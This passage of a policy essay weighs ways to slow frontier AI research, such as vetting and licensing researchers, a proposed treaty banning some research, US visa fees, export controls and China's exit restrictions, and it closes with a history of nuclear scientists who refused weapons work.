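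Vetting can fail even when it covers few people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died before any trial. An expert panel later found that the Army had given him access to anthrax despite a psychiatric history that should have disqualified him.

In both systems, the approval covers a particular site or material. A biologist who fails the check can't open the freezer but can still study harmless bacteria, teach or publish. The closest equivalents at a frontier AI company are:

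- copying or changing model weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone with enough chips run the model
- starting a training run above a set size on a large cluster of chips
- switching off or changing the software that monitors AI agents
- reading unpublished training methods

A company could require two approved people for the first three, as the military does for weapons. Regulators would not have to define a frontier researcher or write an exam on safe AI, because the systems a person can use would determine whether they need approval. AI agents that can read the same files as human staff would need approval too.

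Vetting would help mainly against theft and sabotage. An approved person who leaves can no longer copy the weights, but still knows how the company trained them. The checks also test whether people are reliable, not whether the project is wise. Nuclear vetting helped the armed forces keep large numbers of weapons and was never meant to slow their production.

Licensing and vetting could also make it more dangerous for researchers to refuse work. Whoever can withdraw access can remove a researcher from frontier work without formally punishing them, and might treat a critic as a security risk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information makes this danger easy to imagine. Researchers would need written reasons for losing access and a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

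### Banning kinds of research

A ban on certain research would apply to everyone, whatever their qualifications and wherever they worked. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

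The treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that lets people train it outside monitored facilities, or that improves AI chips. A new international body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal.

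Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing power would fail without it. They estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one at today's forbidden level in a little over four years. The Transformer alone improved efficiency by about as much as two years of progress.

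Each country would set penalties high enough to deter its researchers. These could include prison, which China imposed on the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had done forbidden research.

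The number of people to watch depends on how far the ban extends. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no lists, they estimated about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people at known companies, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it would be much harder to find a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

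The draft is also based on the outdated view that AI models are not capable enough to advance AI research much on their own. Claude now leads part of Anthropic's research, so a ban would also have to cover what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them.

### Licensing the person or the company

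Sharma prefers licensing individuals to licensing companies because people can take a license with them when they change jobs. Licensed engineers could leave a large company, start their own and show investors proof of their ability, whereas licensing companies would push talent toward the few firms that can afford to comply. A personal license also gives an engineer grounds to resist a manager. However, many frontier researchers already have other jobs to go to, and most lack a rule for deciding which work to refuse.

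The case for licensing companies instead of individual researchers is that the company controls the work. It owns the chips, sets the budget and decides when to release a model. It can also pay damages that would bankrupt an individual. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, so each could reasonably say that someone else was responsible for the dangerous part. A regulator would also have far fewer companies than people to supervise. If AI takes over most of the research, a company license will still apply to the work that personal licenses no longer cover.

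Governments can license both companies and individuals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each power plant and the individual operators at its controls. An AI regulator could license the company and require a named, licensed person to approve each large training run, with legal protection for refusing. That would give a few senior researchers a formal veto without requiring staff who clean data to pass a licensing exam.

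The main federal bills on frontier AI in 2026 put duties on the companies that develop models and give the government powers over the models. None of the bills appears to create a license for individual researchers.

### Free speech and capture by incumbents

American free-speech law limits how far licensing or a research ban could go. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to give speech by professionals less protection than other speech, though it said states may regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. That year a federal court ruled for Mats Järlström, whom Oregon's engineering board had fined $500 after he called himself an engineer while criticizing the timing of traffic lights.

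Supporters of licensing can reply that starting a training run on thousands of chips is conduct, even if the code that controls it is speech. A license limited to large training runs would probably survive a free-speech challenge on that ground. Sharma's version avoids much of this dispute by leaving research out.

A ban on teaching and publishing is much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. In 1979 the US government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. Putting the ban in a treaty would not solve this, because a treaty can't override constitutional rights.

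Any licensing board risks capture. The people who know enough to set standards for frontier AI mostly work for frontier companies and own shares in them. They could write rules that their employers already meet and newcomers can't afford to, or set the standards too low. Sharma accepts that doctors have used licensing boards to keep their own numbers down. The proposed remedies are to give at least half the seats to people who don't practice AI engineering, to have a separate agency enforce the standards, and to use antitrust law against boards that exclude competitors.

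Antitrust law would be a weak check on the federal board Sharma wants, because it generally doesn't apply to federal agencies. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to act against a North Carolina dental board that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, but that was a state board. For a federal board, Congress would have to write an equivalent check into the statute.

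People who want slower AI development may object less to a board that keeps newcomers out, since fewer researchers would mean less research. But the same board would also decide what license holders may do, and its members would have the most to lose from a rule that stopped their companies' training runs.

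## Immigration rules and limits on leaving

A licensing law binds only people who work where it applies, so a researcher who dislikes it can move. But governments also decide which foreigners may come to do frontier research, what they may see once they arrive and, in some countries, which citizens may leave. These rules clearly affect where AI research happens, but it is harder to establish whether they change how much of it happens.

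### Relocation and real losses

The world's research slows only by the output of people who leave the field or become less productive. Suppose that L researchers leave the field, M move to another country, and each mover's output falls by a share d. The world then loses the work of

L + dM

researchers. If a rule drives 700 people out of a country, and 100 of them quit AI while 600 carry on elsewhere at 80 percent of their old productivity, the country loses 700 researchers. The world loses

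100 + 0.2 × 600 = 220.

Other countries gain the equivalent of 480 of the 700 researchers, so the world loses the equivalent of 220. If there are 5,000 frontier researchers, close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues, the world's supply falls by 4.4 percent. In the equal-weight formula used earlier, with an elasticity of 1, research slows by about 2.2 percent, or eight days a year. If all 700 had moved without losing any productivity, there would be no delay.

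d depends mostly on what the new job offers. Someone who transfers from a company's San Francisco office to its London one can use the same chips and talk to the same colleagues, so d is close to zero. Someone who joins a company with far less computing power may lose a lot. For a few people d will be negative, because the new employer lets them pursue an idea the old one had rejected.

A rule that keeps people from entering a country has the same kind of effect. The world loses the difference between what they would have done there and what they do instead.

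### The main routes into the United States

Foreign researchers mostly use four routes to work at American companies.

| Route | Who can use it | Annual limit | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after study (Optional Practical Training, or OPT) | Foreign graduates of US universities, for one year, or three in science and technology | None | The student |
| H-1B visa | People in jobs that need a specialized degree, usually for up to six years | 85,000, with universities and some nonprofits exempt | The employer |
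| O-1 visa | People with "extraordinary ability", for up to three years at a time | None | An employer or agent |
| Green card (permanent residence) | Several groups of workers and their families | About 140,000 for employment, with a limit per country | Usually the employer, sometimes the worker |

The H-1B limit is 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Employers apply for many more than that, so the government holds a lottery. Since early 2026 it has weighted the lottery toward better-paid jobs, which helps frontier AI companies.

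Well-known researchers can avoid the H-1B lottery with an O-1 visa, for which conference papers, prizes and a high salary count as evidence. The newest graduates, who have few of these, depend on OPT and the H-1B. A green card lets people change employers without losing their immigration status, but the per-country limit means applicants born in India or China can wait many years for one.

In *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, Myers cites a White House report in which 60 percent of noncitizens with AI doctorates in the United States had immigration difficulties, compared with 12 percent of those in other countries. About a third of AI PhDs who left the United States called such difficulties a major factor, according to a 2020 CSET publication, though people who leave for several reasons may not be able to say which one decided it.

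### The $100,000 H-1B fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for new H-1B petitions when the worker would need to get the visa from a consulate abroad. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), the proclamation exempted renewals and foreigners already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. The administration said it wanted to curb abuse of the program and protect American workers.

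Federal courts disagree about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, upheld it, finding that Congress had given the president broad authority to address what he saw as a problem of "economic and national security", Fortune (2025) reported. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had sued and struck the fee down nationwide, reasoning that it was a tax, which the president's power over entry does not cover, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee while the government appeals.

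Trump extended the order anyway, to September 21, 2027, as The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports. When he did, the government still could not collect the money, and appeals in both cases were pending.

The administration is also trying again on a different legal basis. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit. The department calculated the fee by dividing about $8.78 billion in immigration costs at six agencies by 85,000 petitions, according to the law firm Ogletree, which expects court challenges. If finalized, the rule will apply to petitions filed in 2027. Universities and nonprofit or government research organizations would not pay, but companies would pay even for foreigners who had just graduated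 from American universities, as McKenzie reports for the American Institute of Physics.

Other changes affect students. Jackson Hertogs, an immigration law firm, describes an October 2026 proposal to charge $70,000 for OPT and $30,000 for its science and technology extension. A separate rule admits students until a fixed date, instead of for as long as their studies last as before. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warns that many graduates will now need an extension of stay as well as a work permit, so more of them may start work late or have to interrupt it.

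None of this is likely to keep an established frontier researcher out of a frontier company. A fee of $103,265 is about 2 percent of the $5 million packages that standout researchers were getting in early 2025, and an O-1 visa would avoid it. The fees matter more for startups and for people early in their careers, whose value employers can't yet be sure of. They could therefore shrink the pool frontier companies recruit from, but only over several years. They would also give the richest companies an advantage over smaller ones. Companies can also hire the same people abroad. According to BNN Bloomberg, Google's parent, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India as US visa processing has changed.

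### Deemed exports

US export rules can restrict what foreign researchers work on even after they get a visa. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a Chinese colleague the design of a restricted chip, the government treats it as though the engineer had sent the design to China. The rule doesn't cover green card holders or published information.

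Most methods for training language models have not been on the export control lists. But Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's output can sometimes be controlled technology even if the model is not. For instance, someone who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons may receive restricted information in its answers.

If a role involves controlled material, the company may need a license for each foreign employee who holds it. The application includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the employee will pass the technology on. The employee cannot do the work until the officials decide. Exceptions allow some releases to citizens of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. Military technology has its own rules, under which the policy is to refuse all licenses for Chinese citizens.

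In June 2026 the government applied export controls to entire AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also had to cut off its foreign employees' access to the models. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models.

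Those 18 days were an unplanned test of how much a frontier company depends on its foreign staff, although those employees could still work without the two models. Anthropic could compare the progress of teams with many foreign members to that of teams with few, but it would need to account for other disruption, since the suspension also affected customers and presumably took up much of management's time.

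### Vetting foreign staff

Just Security cites The Information's report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the ban out of a June executive order. A milder presidential memorandum that month directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies with security, including staff vetting.

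Just Security would have companies adapt the technology control plans that defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may see what, and on what conditions. The vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run tests for weapons knowledge would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and contact with those countries' agents or citizens.
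- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would undergo something close to a security clearance, with continuous monitoring.

AI companies would also need to log the prompts staff send to internal models and the outputs they get back. A model can generate restricted information that no file contains, so a log of opened files is not enough.

Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone generally has to tell the person, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give companies only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state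 procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

That would solve the employer's problem but leave researchers worse off, because those who lose access over a secret recommendation can't correct a mistake in it. The proposed questions concern conduct rather than nationality, but someone with parents in Shanghai will travel to China and talk to Chinese citizens more than someone with parents in Ohio. Officials would have to decide how much ordinary family contact counts, and the more weight they gave it, the closer the system would come to the nationality test it was designed to avoid.

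The danger that vetting is meant to address is real. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. But like the vetting of nuclear weapons staff, these checks would do little to slow research, unless companies found them so burdensome that they stopped hiring foreigners.

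### China's limits on travel

China has tried to keep its AI researchers from taking their knowledge abroad. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources who spoke to a few news organizations. In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Developments Today's *AI talent as a controlled strategic asset* lists data leaks, theft of technology and recruitment by foreign companies as the reported reasons. In the same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

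Bloomberg reported on May 26, 2026 that China now required founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, some university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies, but had previously only advised people at these private companies about travel.

On September 28 Bloomberg reported that China had extended its exit restrictions again. The spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now needed permission even for short trips, according to *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the report by InternetUA. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule, and the government reportedly planned to lengthen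 the list. In *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, written for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, 吳 (2026) notes that the rule requires approval for travel but does not ban it entirely, and that it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list.

The reports don't specify how many people are on the list, how officials choose them or how often they refuse a trip. It is also unclear whether researchers come off the list when they resign. If they don't, someone who quit a Chinese AI company in protest would still be unable to leave the country freely.

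China's limits on leaving also have a published legal basis. Exit rules that took effect on September 15, 2026, allow bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security". Citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can also lose the right to leave. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, said that outsiders would learn how China uses this "wide remit" only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, separate investment rules in force since July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, or training people across borders, in connection with prohibited exports.

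Officials grew more concerned when Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents, for about $2 billion. Beijing then ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Travel limits probably do little to slow AI research. Researchers who stay in China keep working there, and mainly lose the ideas and contacts they would have found abroad. The limits could also drive some researchers away. Bloomberg expects that Chinese specialists with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, and Myers notes that young Chinese researchers overseas may hesitate to go home if they might never be able to leave again.

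### Offers from other countries

Countries also compete for researchers who are free to move. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, who can apply without an employer or an invitation. When the visa launched, the government had published few details on who would qualify or whether holders could take an ordinary job. Many Chinese people objected online that the country's own graduates were struggling to find work. China recruits established scientists through programs such as Qiming, which, according to Just Security, also target leading foreign researchers with no ties to China.

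In 2023 Canada offered open work permits to people who held American H-1B visas, and it reached its limit of 10,000 applications in less than two days. Applying cost little and didn't oblige anyone to move, so the response is evidence of interest more than of migration. In 2025 the European Union announced €500 million to attract researchers, and Britain and Canada announced funds of their own.

These programs mostly offer university posts and research grants, but frontier researchers need enormous amounts of computing power, so few are likely to leave a leading American company for a grant. The offers are more attractive to students and academics who have not yet joined such a company.

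### What studies of displacement have found

The best evidence on offshoring comes from Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), which uses confidential data on American multinational companies. It compares companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers with those that did not, before and after the annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. It also uses the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when chance determined which companies got their workers. For each rejected worker, the companies added about 0.4 jobs at their foreign offices, mainly in Canada, India and China. The most international companies added about 0.9.

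The other 0.6 of each worker's research may not have disappeared. Glennon counted only jobs at the same company, so a rejected engineer who joined a different employer in Bangalore would not appear. Among the most international companies, relocation was close to complete. These companies are probably the best guide to Google or Meta, which already have research offices in several countries.

Another lottery study, *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022), found that companies lost little when they were denied a visa. It compared companies that won and lost the H-1B lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents, and the new worker partly displaced others the company would have employed. This suggests that typical H-1B workers were fairly replaceable, although most did ordinary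 technical jobs.

In the 1920s the United States introduced quotas that sharply reduced immigration from eastern and southern Europe. *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (Moser and San, 2020) estimates, from biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists, that the quotas kept out over 1,100 scientists by 1955. It also finds that after the quotas, patenting by American scientists in fields where eastern and southern European scientists had been active fell by 68 percent relative to other fields.

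The number of scientists in those fields fell, and so did the number of patents each of them produced, apparently because those who remained had lost colleagues who made them more productive. In the formula above, this would be an extra loss among researchers who never moved. However, Moser and San measured only American invention. Some of the missing scientists worked elsewhere and others died in the war, so the study can't show how much the world lost because of the quotas alone.

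In a more recent case, the US Department of Justice started the China Initiative in November 2018, under the first Trump administration, to prosecute economic espionage. The initiative led to investigations of many academics of Chinese origin, often over undisclosed links to China. The Biden administration ended it in 2022.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers. About 900 left American institutions in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, and the rise sped up after 2018. The share who went to China grew from roughly half to two thirds. In a survey of about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese origin, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had previously won federal grants now avoided applying for them. The study had no comparison group for the departures, and China's universities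 were improving throughout this period, so the China Initiative can't explain all of the increase.

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used a comparison group and found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program between 2016 and 2019. Those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. In both cases, students more often chose other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists who remained in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

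That last figure is a real but small loss to research, equal to the work of 20 to 60 people among 1,000 researchers. Most of the other effects were changes in where the work was done. None of these studies covers frontier AI companies, and both the decline in productivity and the cost of moving could be larger where the work depends on a few very large collections of chips. A researcher who moves to China today also moves to a country that US export controls keep from buying the most advanced chips.

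### How a visa weakens refusal

Researchers on temporary visas take a greater risk when they refuse an employer's request. If they quit or lose their job, people on an H-1B or O-1 generally have up to 60 days to find a new employer willing to file a petition, change to another status or leave the country. The period is shorter if their permission to stay expires first. Graduates on OPT may be unemployed for no more than 90 days in total, or 150 with the science and technology extension.

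A researcher on an H-1B with $20 million in vested shares can't resign from a frontier company and live on savings in the United States for years, as a wealthy citizen could, because the visa depends on having a job. They may also have a house there, children at school and a spouse whose permission to work depends on the researcher's. If their green card application is at an early stage, a new employer may have to start it again.

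The time limit also affects where researchers go when they resign. A rival frontier company has immigration lawyers and can file a petition within days. A small safety organization may never have sponsored anyone, and a researcher who wants to found one must first get a visa through it. A visa holder who resigns over the dangers of AI is therefore under pressure to take another job in frontier AI, which makes it more likely that the resignation will only move their work to another company.

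The way a researcher refuses to work can affect their immigration status. Under federal regulations, H-1B workers don't violate their status merely by joining a strike, although the strike doesn't extend their stay. Employer-approved unpaid leave is usually safe too. Resigning or being fired starts the 60-day grace period at once. A conditional pledge to strike together would therefore suit visa holders better than a pledge to resign, but as explained earlier, the law might not protect a strike over the danger to the public. In that case, an employer could fire the strikers, and those on visas would lose the most.

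Direct evidence on how visas affect refusal is lacking, but there is some evidence on ordinary job changes. Hunt and Xie (2019), in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, found that people on temporary visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans, and moved more once they received green cards. Visas evidently don't stop people from taking a better offer. The increase after a green card suggests that some had been waiting for one before changing jobs, and a person with no other offer has more reason to wait.

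The number of frontier researchers in this position is unclear. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, but many of them have green cards or citizenship, and companies don't publish figures. If a large share of a team is on visas, the thresholds in Granovetter's model will be higher and a walkout will be less likely to spread.

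A government that wanted researchers to act as a check on their employers could lengthen the grace period from 60 days to a year, or give frontier researchers green cards that don't depend on a sponsor. Either change would make it easier for researchers to refuse work they object to, but it would also attract more of them to the United States, which might speed up American AI development.

### Whether governments should restrict movement

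The security argument for restriction is that researchers take tacit knowledge with them when they leave. Export controls on chips are also less effective if the people who know how to use the chips go to a rival. This argument supports careful control over access to weights and unpublished methods much more strongly than it supports a $100,000 visa fee, which doesn't distinguish spies from other applicants.

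People who want slower AI development could argue, by contrast, that if researchers are most productive in the United States, keeping them out reduces the world's research output even though they go on working. In *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) followed medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those who moved to the United States later produced up to six times as much research as those who moved elsewhere, after adjusting for their Olympiad scores. Part of that gap must reflect which medalists American universities chose, but it suggests that d can be large for someone who never gets into the country.

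Restricting immigration to slow AI development might cause a small delay now but make a larger one harder to arrange, which is a serious drawback for people who want a slowdown. Researchers whom the United States turns away will build up the industry in other countries, so a future agreement to slow down would need more governments to take part. A limit is easier to enforce when most frontier research happens under one or two legal systems.

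Supporters of open immigration usually want to speed up AI development. Just Security argues that immigrants helped give the United States its lead in AI, and that treating every foreigner as a risk would push researchers toward competitors, above all China. The lottery studies suggest that American companies could absorb a modest restriction. The 1920s quotas suggest that a severe and lasting one would harm American research much more than the number of people kept out would imply.

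Freedom of movement is a separate objection, even to restrictions that work. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but no general right to enter another. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits on leaving if they are necessary for national security, among other reasons. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. Even by the treaty's standard, a secret list that also covers researchers' children would be hard to justify.

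Philosophers disagree about whether a country may stop skilled people from leaving for the benefit of others. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor country may require graduates whose training it paid for to serve for a limited time, if they knew the terms beforehand. Michael Blake replies that a state's authority over people depends on their living there, so it may not force them to stay in order to keep that authority. Brock's argument is about doctors and other professionals whom poor countries badly need, and it is weaker for a rich country that wants to stay ahead in AI. It might justify asking a researcher on a public scholarship to repay it or to work in the country for two years, but not stopping an engineer at a private company from attending a conference abroad.

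## What refusal and migration did in weapons science

Weapons scientists have refused work, petitioned governments and moved between countries since the 1940s, so the results of their choices are much clearer than the results of AI researchers' choices. None of their refusals clearly stopped a weapon, though some changed public debate. When governments seized, paid or lost scientists, it sometimes changed who could build weapons and how soon.

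### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave, as he recalls in *Rotblat Account*. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

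The security staff at Los Alamos responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of spying for the Soviets. He could disprove much of it. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Officially, he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and spent the rest of his career in medical physics.

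This secrecy made it much less likely that a walkout would spread as in Granovetter's model, because Rotblat's colleagues did not know that he had left in protest. Many also had reasons to stay. Some told him they were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral doubts, although he wrote this 40 years later and had not been able to discuss the subject with them at the time. Los Alamos tested the bomb less than seven months after he left.

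Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, seven of them proposed in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the United States demonstrate it on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would protect the United States for more than a few years. They expected other countries to need three or four years to reach the American position of 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

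Four physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected a demonstration of the bomb. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers asked President Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms announced in detail. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* reproduces a stricter earlier draft, which would have ruled out using the bomb in that phase of the war. Szilard rewrote that draft, which had 59 signatures, to attract more.

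Truman never saw the petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how military authorities stopped it from circulating at Oak Ridge, while Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos. Groves then held it until August, and an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret. Many project workers could not have signed anyway, because they didn't know they were building a bomb.

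Many other scientists in Chicago shared the signers' reservations. Groves had the laboratory's scientists polled, and only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in the most effective way, according to *Unexpected Opposition*. Another 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender.

By then, however, the Chicago scientists had little labor left to withhold. The petition is dated July 17, the day after the first nuclear test, so even a complete walkout would not have kept the first bombs from the Army. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Few of the signers went on to work in the weapons industry, either because they could not get a security clearance or because they still objected.

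### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists objected to the hydrogen bomb much earlier, when nobody knew how to build one. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered an all-out effort to develop it. None of the eight members present supported the effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed inviting other nations to renounce it too.

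The committee recommended more effort on tactical atomic bombs in the same report, so it was not refusing to work on nuclear weapons in general. It also estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Truman announced in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

Refusal then became a practical problem for Los Alamos. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses letters and government records to show how hard it was to recruit theoretical physicists. Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime theory division, told the laboratory's director that he would stay out of the project, though a war might change his mind, and Richard Feynman also refused to come. Oppenheimer's neutrality was discouraging younger physicists at Princeton, so the director wanted him to encourage them.

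After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other opponents of the hydrogen bomb reluctantly agreed to give advice. Fermi also went to Los Alamos to work on the calculations. Bethe still hoped to find that the bomb was impossible. In March 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed a new design, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet". Bethe had always said he would work on the weapon if the Soviets might get it first, and he joined fully once it looked feasible.

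Meanwhile, John Wheeler had set up a group at Princeton for people who would not come to the project, explaining that he had "decided to take the work to the men". He wrote to Feynman that there was at least a 40 percent chance of war by September and that Feynman would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else. Feynman declined again.

Teller blamed the slow progress on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 partly on a shortage of theorists, but it was slow mainly because the original design didn't work. The new design came a little over 13 months after Truman's announcement, and the United States tested a full hydrogen bomb almost 20 months after that, in November 1952. Even if the missing physicists would have found the new design on the first day, their absence delayed that stage by no more than those 13 months. The delay was probably much shorter, because a bigger team might have spent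 the time trying to rescue the old design.

The conditions that opponents attached to their refusal mattered more than the number of opponents. A physicist who refuses to work on a weapon unless an enemy might build it first will return as soon as the enemy seems close to building it, and the government has a strong reason to say that the enemy is close. Scientists also risked punishment for their opposition. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after an investigation in which his resistance to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

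### The Göttingen declaration

West German physicists publicly refused weapons work before anyone had asked them to do it. According to Horst Kant, a historian of science, 14 of them wrote privately to the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in November 1956, alarmed by reports that the government wanted nuclear weapons for its army. After meeting Strauss, they agreed not to publish their concerns. Then, in April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared tactical nuclear weapons to artillery.

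A week later, 18 leading scientists published a declaration urging West Germany to renounce all nuclear weapons. They said that none of them would help produce, test or use such weapons, according to the translation published by the University of Göttingen. They supported peaceful nuclear research. Adenauer invited a delegation to Bonn, and the scientists largely held to their position.

Nobody has shown that the 18 scientists' refusal kept West Germany from building a bomb. In 1954 the country had already promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. The government mainly wanted aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, and it did not need the scientists for that. Adenauer won an absolute majority in September 1957, and parliament approved the equipment in March 1958. The refusal might have mattered more if secret talks with France and Italy about joint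 production had succeeded, but Charles de Gaulle ended them in 1958.

The declaration did affect public opinion. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that it stimulated debate and gave later protest movements something to cite. It also made the signers better known. Lorenz argues that they acted partly out of moral responsibility and partly in the interests of nuclear physics, which would benefit if the public associated it with peaceful energy.

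The 18 signers stayed united for about a year. In May 1958 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had drafted most of the declaration, published an article on living with the bomb that several of the others took as a retreat. Max von Laue wanted to stop him from speaking for the group, but Otto Hahn disagreed. Some signers who worked on reactors no longer wanted to take political positions.

### The pledge against Star Wars money

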